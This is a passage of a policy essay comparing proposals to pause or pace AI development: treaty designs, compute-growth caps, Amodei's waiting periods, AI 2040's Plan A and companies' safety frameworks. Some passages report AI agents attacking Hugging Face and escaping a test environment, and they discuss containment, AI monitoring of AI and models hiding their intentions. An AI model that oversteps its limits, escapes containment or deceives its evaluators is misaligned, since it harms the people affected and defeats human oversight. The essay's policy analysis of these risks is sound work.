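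### Five years and a new body

Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. In that time, its members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the restrictions. These conditions must deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. If extraordinary events occurred, a state could withdraw with four months' notice.

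Finke models the proposal on the treaties that protect the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states committed themselves mainly to research, and two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order because AI changes so much faster. The limits would apply at once, and states would use the research to decide when to loosen them.

This is a sensible way to use what people learn during a stop, and governments could sign without first agreeing on what "safe" means. But it postpones the hardest negotiation. NATO has 32 members, so with China there would be 33 states to persuade. If each had an independent 95% chance of accepting the proposed conditions, the chance that all of them would accept would be 18%. Finke suggests that the treaty could let a smaller group of members decide instead.

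The recommendation leaves open what happens if the members can agree on neither conditions nor an extension. If the limit then lapses, a state that wants to resume development can reject every proposal until it does, and the agreement becomes a pause of fixed length. If the limit continues, a state that is behind in AI can block its rivals for as long as it likes. The US bioethics commission faced a similar choice over human cloning and recommended a ban that would expire unless Congress renewed it.

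The cap would also weaken in the meantime, as better methods let developers train more capable models within it. Finke acknowledges that a compute cap doesn't pause AI. The limit could therefore loosen a great deal without states meeting any condition, unless they also lowered the cap or restricted research.

The four-month notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to catch up and starts building one. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so a member that gave notice on the first day would be free to leave when the rival's was finished. If the member's intelligence agencies took a month to detect the construction, it would still be bound for a month after the data centre was finished, although the rival would then have to train its model. Finke would leave out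 the withdrawal clause if no such rival existed, partly because the Washington treaty was fairly successful. But that treaty also let one state end the limits for everybody, though more slowly.

### Conditions for ending a longer halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* plans for a halt that might last decades. It says that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but would probably not be enough. It favors preparing for a long halt that leaders can shorten over preparing for a short one that proves inadequate.

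They suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

1. Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in their field.
2. There is an established consensus that their methods work on superintelligence.
3. Governments have strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI.
4. A globally monitored project exists to develop AI with due caution.

World leaders might add requirements on unemployment, the concentration of power and international stability. The details are open to debate, and the draft gives no precise test for any of the four requirements. Only the US and China would sit on its governing council at first, so their governments would probably decide when to lift the stop.

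Requiring all the conditions together makes the stop less likely to end too early, because an error about one of them isn't enough to lift it, but it also makes the stop less likely to end at all. If each of the four conditions had an even chance of being met within 20 years, and they were independent, all four would be met in about 6% of cases. Adding three more with the same odds would reduce that to less than 1%. The real chances are probably higher, since governments that cooperate well enough to control misuse are also more likely to set up a joint project. Even so, each added condition makes the stop more likely to be permanent.

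The halt might also end for a reason that isn't on the list. The draft acknowledges that leaders may one day suspect a secret project to build superintelligence, and would then have to weigh the risk of keeping the agreement against the risk of abandoning it and building superintelligence themselves. If they abandoned it, the halt would end because enforcement had failed, even though AI was no safer.

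### Building in order to test

Ball objects to every condition about safety. He argues that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculating. They have to build at least large parts of it and test them in a constrained setting, which a ban forbids. If the ban applies to everyone, nobody can gather the evidence needed to lift it. If governments authorise one group to do the work, that group has a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. Ball worries about this more than about losing a race with China. He most fears tyranny, in which a few people control the state through AI and most others have little say over their lives.

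One reply is that researchers can learn a great deal from weaker systems. The draft agreement would leave existing models in use and allow smaller training runs with official approval, so work on understanding and supervising AI could continue. Tegmark would have companies build tools that they can show to be controllable. These are good reasons to expect progress during a stop. However, the draft's best argument for a halt is that much harder alignment problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If that is right, stopping early is wise, but years of success with weaker systems would provide little evidence about those problems. This is a reason to doubt the draft's first condition for ending the halt.

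Mathematical proof might avoid this problem, because it doesn't depend on a new system behaving like the old ones. Finke describes a plan by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to extract the algorithms that a neural network has learned and then prove that they meet safety requirements. Many developers treat this as intractable. Even if it worked, people would have to state the right requirements, and a proof that a system never causes the harms on a list doesn't protect against a harm that nobody thought to include.

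Governments could also raise the limit in small steps, as Finke envisages, and test each new generation before allowing the next. Researchers would then build part of the way to superintelligence, as Ball says they must, without jumping straight to it. But the risks of each step would add up. If there were ten steps and each carried a 1% chance of a disaster that the tests had missed, the total risk would be almost 10%. Small steps help most if the early failures are small enough to survive and learn from.

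The other reply is to accept that someone must build the dangerous systems and try to make the builder accountable. In a joint project, rival governments could watch one another and decide together how much to spend on safety, while the limits still applied to everyone outside the project. The draft adds that without an agreement, a private company will probably build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control. A project under several governments looks better than that.

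The project is still a monopoly, though, and Ball compares it with a world in which many companies develop AI gradually and nobody controls all of it. Whether the project is safer depends on whether that world is stable or would end with a single winner anyway. The project's members could also collude at everyone else's expense. Governments may share Ball's reluctance, since Finke points out that a successful project could become powerful compared with any one of them. Anyone who proposes a conditional stop should therefore say who will do the dangerous experiments and who can overrule them, though the objection doesn't show that such a stop must fail.

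### Permanent or conditional

Supporters of a conditional stop assume that researchers can make superintelligence safe and that others will be able to tell when they have. Supporters of a permanent ceiling may deny either assumption, or may not want superintelligence even if it is safe. The two kinds of stop have the same effect as long as nobody has found a way to make superintelligence safe and nobody lifts the conditional stop in the mistaken belief that someone has.

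That proviso explains why pessimists often prefer a permanent ceiling. Suppose that researchers have a one-in-five chance of solving the problem within 50 years, and that the judges would always approve a real solution but would have a 5% chance of approving a false one if there were no real one. They would then approve a real solution in 20% of cases and a false one in 4%, so one approval in six would be a mistake. If the chance of a real solution were only 1%, about five approvals in six would be mistakes. Someone who thinks the problem nearly impossible should therefore distrust an announcement that researchers have solved it. If better judges had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of approving a false solution, about 9% of approvals would be mistaken even with a 1% chance of a real one.

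A conditional stop also gives companies a financial reason to work on safety. Tegmark estimates that leading AI companies spend about 1% of their budgets on safety, far less than drug companies, which can't sell a medicine until they have tested it. If AI developers had to show that their systems were safe before going further, they would profit from safety research. A permanent ceiling would not create this incentive. But developers would profit just as much from a system that only appeared safe, so the incentive helps only if whoever judges the systems is independent and hard to fool.

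The choice also depends on how governments describe what they forbid. Finke suggests that a limit based on dangerous abilities, instead of computing power, might not need a relaxation condition, because it would restrict only what was dangerous. For example, a ban on uncontrollable superintelligence could be permanent and still allow superintelligence that people could control, so in practice it would be a conditional stop on superintelligence. Russell could support such a ban without contradiction. It would not satisfy signers who object to superintelligence on grounds of human dignity, or most of the 30% of Americans who say that nobody should ever build it.

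## Targets for the pace and direction of development

A treaty that raised its compute cap in small steps, as Finke suggests, would set a path for AI development as well as a limit. Other proposals set a path without a limit, specifying how fast developers should go or what they should build first.

### A limit on growth in training compute

Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023) proposed that humanity keep the growth of AI training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so under this limit the largest permitted run would grow by a factor of 1.58 each year, doubling every 18 months and growing a hundredfold in ten years. At the time, the largest real runs were growing by about 0.5 OOMs a year, or a factor of 100,000 in ten years.

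The limit starts from 10²⁴ FLOP, Nardo's estimate for the largest run in 2022. The largest permitted run F in year Y is given by

log₁₀ F = 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022).

OpenAI used an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4. The logarithm of that number is 25.45, which the limit would have reached about 7.2 years after the start of 2022. OpenAI would therefore have released GPT-4 in March 2029 instead of March 2023. The limit for 2026 is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the amount used to train GPT-4.

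Nardo chose a starting date that had already passed so that nobody could get a looser limit by stalling negotiations. If the limit had started from the size models had reached when governments signed, each year of delay would have doubled every later limit, at the growth rate of 2023.

The proposal also tries to account for better methods, which weaken a fixed cap every year. A model's "footprint" includes the computation used to create any earlier model it builds on. If a new method cuts the computation needed for a given result by a factor r, developers must multiply the footprint of any model that uses the method by r.

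This adjustment makes the target much stricter than it looks. If methods improve threefold a year, as the draft international agreement on superintelligence estimates, a developer whose footprint may grow only 1.58 times a year must cut the operations it actually performs by almost half every year. After ten years, its largest run could use only about one 590th as many operations as at the start. But Nardo mentions an adjustment only for major innovations. If gradual improvements don't count, developers could go much faster without breaking the limit. Someone would also have to estimate r for methods that companies keep secret.

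Nardo argues that going faster would bring little benefit, because an economy needs five to ten years to absorb a shock as large as ChatGPT. That is plausible for offices and schools, which change slowly and could have spent those years finding uses for existing models. It is less plausible for research, because mathematicians can use a proof as soon as they have it, and the models that proved famous conjectures in 2026 would almost certainly have exceeded the limit.

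### Amodei's case for slowing down now

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, and compares studying alignment on that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

He changed his mind in 2026 because AI began to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In September he warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He saw the problem as wider than OpenAI and, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had had similar but less serious incidents, partly because it had failed to filter out some broken training environments.

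The September essay sets out a plan in three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Infobae reports that this would require the US government to exempt them from competition law.
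3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei compares a possible speed limit on recursive self-improvement to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and thinks it is only just achievable.

In September, Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, letting outsiders watch. Infobae calls this a serious measure but objects that it doesn't slow anything down, and that every measure that would have slowed Anthropic depended on somebody else.

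The first step has also made the most progress, since OpenAI soon promised the same access. But Mowshowitz says neither company has given evaluators everything an employee would see, because both have trade secrets to protect. Governments have resisted the other steps. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the essay, while President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins" and China's president, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook". The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline could help after an accident, but it wouldn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

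In an open letter, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies have made a more modest request, that the government support an international effort to develop the tools a deliberate slowdown would require. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, support such preparation, starting with measures that would have few downsides if the fears turned out to be exaggerated. Preparing does not set a pace, but without it a government might be unable to tell who was exceeding any limit it set.

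### A waiting period between generations

In November, Amodei proposed a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt. Under his proposal, the law would require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly more capable model. During that time, nobody could use the model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the period much longer.

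Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company may extend it over time.

A short wait makes little difference at today's pace, but would matter much more if AI could build each new model within days. The table assumes that work on the next model begins only when the wait ends.

| Time needed to build the next model | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
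|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 days (12% longer) | 210 days (75% longer) |
| 30 days | 44 days (47% longer) | 120 days (4 times as long) |
| 7 days | 21 days (3 times as long) | 97 days (about 14 times as long) |

The best argument for the rule is that it limits how many times a year one model can help build the next, however fast AI becomes at research. The limit would be 26 times with a 14-day wait, or about four with a 90-day wait. But the rule doesn't limit how much more capable each model may be than the last, so a company could respond by building fewer models with larger improvements between them.

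The actual delay would also be shorter than the table suggests, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. If the new model makes research twice as fast as the old one, researchers using the old model would get as much done in a 14-day wait as they would in seven days with the new one, so the company would lose only seven days.

A company could also avoid the legal waiting period by making many small updates to a model, none of which made it "significantly" more capable. Anthropic's own version exempts work on alignment and security, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Such work is often hard to separate from work on capabilities, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

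Another worry is that rules of this kind will expand. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, supports laws to keep people in real control of how companies develop AI. But he fears that alarm about self-improvement will lead to policies that treat any use of AI in AI research as dangerous, much as he thinks parts of the climate movement came to oppose energy use itself. A waiting period avoids most of this danger as long as it stays short, because it delays the use of a new model in research rather than forbidding it.

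Anthropic's delay of its next training run from November to January is harder to assess. The Straits Times reports that the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if the work isn't good enough by January. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. It accepts that the delay probably happened, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic may have used the time well, but rivals can hardly match a delay they cannot check.

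### Slowing down near an unseen cliff

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. He argues that the driver needs to stop. In September he understood Amodei to be proposing to slow to about 50 km/h, but after reading about the 14-day wait, he revised that figure to 85 km/h.

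Häggström supposes that once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, will pass before the company can no longer stop its AI. If all progress halts during each 14-day wait, the rule adds 84 days in total. He considers both assumptions optimistic. On the same assumptions, the legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days.

Amodei has said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's own rule, a 14-day wait, would provide less than three months. The version he wants in law would provide 12 to 18 months, but only six to nine if researchers kept working with the previous model and the new one would have doubled their speed. By Amodei's standard, Anthropic's wait is far too short, and the legal one may be too short as well.

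The comparison with driving supports Häggström less if the driver can see even a little way ahead. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 50 km/h needs only about 31% of the distance it needs at 90 km/h, though at 85 km/h it still needs 89%. Evaluators and alignment researchers try to see the edge sooner, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists testing and the study of what happens inside models among Amodei's planned uses of the extra time. Slowing down helps if these methods reveal the danger and the developer then stops, but it only delays reaching the edge if a dangerous model can hide its intentions.

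Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a stop or pause altogether: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. The first applies to a halt in the US or at Anthropic alone, though Mowshowitz thinks America's lead over China makes it a weaker objection than Amodei supposes. It doesn't apply to a halt that China also observes, so Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would not, his case rests on the benefits and on his belief that people can build AI safely, a belief Häggström rejects.

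Häggström also criticises Amodei for making the longer wait depend on his rivals. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei could reply that a longer wait at Anthropic alone would let a less careful company take the lead. That worry is reasonable for a wait of many months, but less so for an extension from 14 days to 30.

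### AI 2040: Plan A

Amodei's proposals cover the next few models, while the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, describes a path for the next fourteen years. The project, a non-profit led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the message of *AI 2040* as slowing everything down. Its authors expect superintelligence in about 2030 if nobody intervenes. In "Plan A", which they recommend but do not predict, it arrives in 2040.

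Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, describes the main stages:

1. In the late 2020s, the US and China agree to regulate AI jointly. They trace about 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect.
2. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount.
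3. In the mid-2030s, the countries halt progress at about the level of the best human experts. They use enormous numbers of these AIs to work on alignment and other problems.
4. Around 2040, once they are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

The plan limits economic growth as well as AI. Alexander explains that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, after ten years America's would be about nine times as large relative to China's as it was at the start, and America could easily overpower China. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that countries in the scenario cap growth at one doubling a year by trading permits for computing power. Five such years would make an economy 32 times as large.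 By the mid-2030s in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and everyone else lives on a dividend from the AI economy. If these forecasts are right, people would give up much less under a slow path than under an early stop. But the forecasts depend on AI transforming the economy at a speed that many economists would doubt.

Alexander also explains why the authors do not want to go more slowly:

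- Treaties break down. The nuclear arms agreements between the US and Russia lasted for decades, but the last of them expired in 2026.
- A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might build dangerous AI secretly after a little more than a decade.
- Better chips and methods would eventually let a small laboratory train a dangerous model.
- Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue in the meantime.

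Plan A's proponents are not confident that it will work. In the 80,000 Hours interview, they put the chance that something like it happens at 5% to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe, and he accepts the comparison with Russian roulette that Bostrom rejects. A reply on their behalf in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that the deal has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening by 2040, and that a secret project has about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top experts undetected by then. If the 5% to 20% covers only making the deal, the chance that countries both make it and keep it until 2040 is about 2.5% to 10%.

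Kokotajlo still prefers these odds to racing ahead, because he thinks racing would probably lead to people losing control of AI. If racing carried a 50% risk of catastrophe, a ten-year delay would pass the break-even test for people now alive by bringing the risk below about 46%, and 15% is far below that. The case for the plan therefore depends less on the exact risk at the end than on whether a deal would hold and whether racing is as dangerous as Kokotajlo believes.

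Besides limiting the speed of development, Plan A includes a halt in the mid-2030s. Countries lift the halt when they have solved alignment, and it may continue indefinitely if they haven't. This fits poorly with the doubts Plan A expresses about treaties. If the deal begins in 2029 and has an even chance of surviving until 2040, it fails at a rate of about 6% a year, which would give it only about a 27% chance of surviving until 2050. Countries would feel growing pressure to declare the alignment problem solved before the deal broke down.

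### Objections to Plan A

Many critics don't expect superintelligence soon. Mowshowitz does, but he agrees that people who don't should oppose the plan, because it would impose enormous controls to prevent something they think is far away.

Others believe Plan A stops development too late. One commenter in Mowshowitz's survey says a million AIs as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann would escape any political control. Plan A relies on containment, keeping the AIs in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and having AIs from rival companies and countries watch them. Alexander concedes that containment would fail against a superintelligence. It might also fail earlier, since OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment while well below the level of top experts. Dickens' worry that stopping at human level is harder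 than stopping sooner applies here too, although in Plan A the countries have agreed to the halt and built the means to enforce it years beforehand.

A third group doubts that governments can slow the discovery of better methods. The plan requires companies to publish their research, which would reduce the reward for finding a better method first, and gives regulators the power to object to dangerous techniques. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a technique that makes its model subtly cleverer. In this scenario, an American agency with 200 staff, busy with complaints about bias and persuasion, opens talks with the Indian regulator, but companies elsewhere copy the technique before the talks achieve anything. The commenter expects such a system to slow progress by at most a factor of two.

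The commenter would rather dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, and the machines they use, because governments control physical objects better than ideas. If the agreement collapsed, countries would need an estimated 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again. Kokotajlo answers that this might be at least as good as Plan A, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be a much greater threat if nobody else had many.

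Plan A has the opposite problem, because its countries keep building chips. If the deal collapsed, they could race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when it began. Plan A would therefore put China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize or destroy them. By its own estimate, the plan would fail about half the time, so this safeguard is one of its most important parts. It is also one of the least tested, since each government would have to keep its main source of wealth within its rival's reach.

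China might also refuse a deal that kept it in second place, and the US might refuse to give up its lead. Alexander thinks China would welcome an enforced tie because it is losing. Mowshowitz expects agreement to be difficult but notes that other deals looked impossible until governments signed them.

Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the plan, suggested removing the dates so readers would focus on the details. The authors kept them but call the timetable provisional. Alexander says they would recommend a different speed if the evidence changed, so 2040 is their best guess rather than a deadline.

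### What to build first

A path can also set the order in which developers build different kinds of AI. This may matter more than the overall speed, because slowing everything equally doesn't change what comes first. Suppose that AI able to break into almost any computer is four years away and software that can resist it is six years away. If all AI work slows to half its speed, the attacks become possible in eight years and the defence is ready in twelve, so the gap grows from two years to four. But if developers keep the attacking AI on its original schedule and work twice as fast on the defence, the defence is ready in three years and there is no gap. A general slowdown helps mainly with preparations that don't depend on AI, such as new laws and inspections.

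Kokotajlo thinks the world would be much safer if AI companies automated their own work last, but they are automating it first. This makes sense for a company because its programmers understand their own work best and faster research helps it beat its rivals. Kokotajlo suggests that governments might require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and no more than 20% for research and development. Inspectors could check this fairly easily, but because the rule limits only the share, a company that doubled its total computing power could still double the amount it uses for research.

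Aguirre's Tool AI, which stays under human control, is the clearest goal of this kind. Developers could prioritize building it without a treaty or a test for superintelligence.

Narrowness alone doesn't make a tool safe. The economist Noah Smith, introducing Fist and Khan's essay, notes that AI can already design viruses not found in nature. A system that did only that would be narrow and would do nothing without instructions, but it could be far more dangerous than a general chatbot. A "tools first" approach therefore also needs to judge each tool by what people could do with it. Ball fears that policies meant to prevent recursive self-improvement will also ban progress in crucial fields such as biomedicine, where tools might save the most lives.

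A related argument is that the field should stop treating AGI as its goal.

1. A shared goal influences which problems researchers choose, what investors pay for and what counts as success.
2. AGI is a poor goal because nobody agrees on what it means.
3. Under most definitions, reaching AGI means removing every remaining weakness, including those that keep AI dependent on people.
4. Researchers can pursue most of what people want from AI, such as a treatment for a disease, as a goal in its own right.

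If these premises are true, developers would do better to decide which results they want and build systems only as general as each result requires. For example, a group working on new antibiotics would have no reason to give its system long-term memory or the ability to run a business.

Premise 4 is the most doubtful. Companies have recently obtained some of their most impressive scientific results with general models, and the best tool for finding a new antibiotic may be one that can also write software and read the whole literature. A series of specific goals could therefore lead to AGI anyway. Polanyi, Stanley and Lehman would object to steering research towards any ambitious goal, but AGI is also an ambitious goal, so their arguments apply to it at least as much as to a cure for cancer. Dropping AGI as a goal would not force anyone to do anything, so it would be easier than a ban but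 much less reliable.

### A pace without an end

Nardo modelled the target of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year on the Paris Agreement's aim of keeping global warming well below 2°C. Nardo gave no justification or policy for the number so that people with different reasons could support it. But the target limits only the rate of growth, like a climate agreement that slowed warming without limiting how high temperatures could eventually rise. By 2050, it would permit a training run about 400,000 times as large as the largest of 2022, and the proposal doesn't cover what should happen after that.

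A target for the pace of development is enough for some purposes. If the main worry is that workers, schools and courts can't adapt quickly enough, a steady pace would solve the whole problem without putting any level of AI off limits. Such a target is also a real commitment if outsiders can measure the pace, because they can tell whether a developer has broken it.

A target rate is much less useful to people who fear losing control of AI, because it specifies when a dangerous system may arrive but not what would keep anyone from building it. It also leaves open how to choose the rate. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using aligned AIs to monitor other AIs. According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak knows of no good way to set or enforce one.

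The right speed depends on how long safety work takes, which probably varies a lot from one model to the next. If researchers needed three months to understand one model and three years to understand its successor, any fixed rate would be too slow for the first or too fast for the second. Developers could instead wait after each model until the safety work was finished, but that would be a series of conditional stops, as Altman and Pachocki propose. Anthropic's rule sets a fixed wait, so on the fifteenth day the company may use a new model to work on its successor, even if its researchers understand the model no better than they did on the first day.

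## What developers have said they would stop for

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a smaller commitment than the one it made in September 2023, when it promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety work fell behind. Other companies soon published similar promises. Anthropic and OpenAI have since built models that approach or cross the thresholds they set, so there is now some evidence about whether developers stop when they said they would.

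### How a safety framework works

Companies make these promises in safety frameworks, documents that explain how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a good framework contains if-then commitments of the kind Karnofsky recommends, which pair a measurable sign of a dangerous capability with the safeguards it requires. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would pause development or release until they were.

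Anthropic committed to pausing if its models crossed a threshold for biological weapons risk before stricter safeguards were ready. Its models came close to the threshold, and the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed it, so it introduced the safeguards in May 2025. These included classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic didn't have to pause, because the safeguards were ready.

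A halting clause requires a company to stop only if a dangerous capability would arrive before the safeguard for it is ready, so a well-prepared company never has to stop. If the capability is 12 months away and the safeguard takes 18 months to build, the company must pause for six months. If it had started on the safeguard six months sooner, it would not have to pause at all. A company therefore has to show that it will keep this commitment only when its safeguards are late.

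### What the companies have promised

OpenAI and Meta made the firmest promises. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of any model that reached its highest risk level, called Critical, until it had specified adequate safeguards. In its February 2025 framework, Meta committed to stop developing any model that reached Meta's own critical threshold if it couldn't reduce the risk. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, allowed the company either to put work on hold or to add other protections. xAI's 2025 framework mainly covered systems already running, which xAI would shut down temporarily if leaving them on made a catastrophe much more likely. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises delays in two specific situations and otherwise says only that it would "strongly consider pausing".

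Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The benchmark is demanding for such a young industry, but a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

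Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when discussing a pause in development, and do not make clear who would make the final decision. None scored 25% or more for stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. An outsider therefore can't predict when such a company would pause, or show that it broke its word if it continues.

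The scores are based on what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its document. Companies also change these documents, and Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened their commitments without explaining why. Anthropic, which had the highest score, rewrote its framework two months after the study appeared, but it published its reasons.

### Anthropic drops the unilateral pause

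PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could no longer keep up with its own safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the promise covered release as well as development. The promise applied regardless of what Anthropic's rivals did.

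Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed it. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

1. The thresholds were harder to judge than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
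2. Governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but the uncertain test results made a weak case.
3. One company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

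The first reason supports the learning argument, since Anthropic discovered a problem with its thresholds that was hard to see in 2023. The third is more troubling, because a missing safeguard was supposed to trigger a pause, but when Anthropic foresaw that some safeguards would be missing, it changed the promise instead. It did so openly, and said it could have kept the old policy by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it would easily comply. That would have been worse, because the public would have kept trusting a promise that required almost nothing of the company.

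The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires regular reports on risk and a published list of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. The July version still includes some promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that greatly accelerates AI research.

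| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until it does at least as well |
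| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Anything else | To "strongly consider" pausing |

The promise for a company in the lead lapses as rivals catch up, so a six-month lead allows a delay of about six months at most. The promise to match careful rivals requires strong evidence about all of them. If Anthropic had five such rivals and each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five met it would be only about one in three. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation people worry about most.

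### The threshold for AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met when AI has doubled the rate of progress. In the company's example, better methods and more computing power together make training nine times as effective each year. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. It is not enough for researchers to feel twice as productive. The distinction matters because, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR found Anthropic's models improving only about twice as fast as before.

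For years Anthropic could say it was below this line, but the evidence for that weakened. On 10 February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold, for AI that could fully automate entry-level research, but admitted that this was increasingly hard to rule out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative. METR also asked Anthropic to make clear that one person in Anthropic's staff survey had never directly answered a key question about whether the model could soon replace a junior researcher.

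In August Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company's private figures gave a factor of 1.97, but METR, after examining internal data for 11 weeks, could not rule out anything from 1.3 to 3. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the test scores fit a figure of about 1.4, because one model came from an unusually large training run. The number alone was therefore too uncertain to show whether the company had crossed the threshold.

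A few days later, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic declared in a filing for its share sale that it had crossed the threshold. It based this on its current rate of progress and what it expected of its next models. It added only that it was evaluating the implications.

Under the new policy, Anthropic does not have to stop when it crosses this threshold. Its plans for that point include projects to explore much stronger security, complete records of its AI development and closer study of how its models behave. Until February, Anthropic's policy also treated a dramatic acceleration of AI research as a threshold, but the company had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. If that promise had still been in force in November, Anthropic would have had to either show that it had the safeguards or stop.

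On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported. Its organisers cited Anthropic's decision to drop the unilateral pause, and its signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Anthropic had already rejected similar criticism in August, telling Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) that its commitment to developing AI safely had not changed. Amodei also argues that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. That may be true, but Anthropic chose those sacrifices itself, and they don't address the complaint that it withdrew the pause, which outsiders could have held it to.

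### OpenAI's pause

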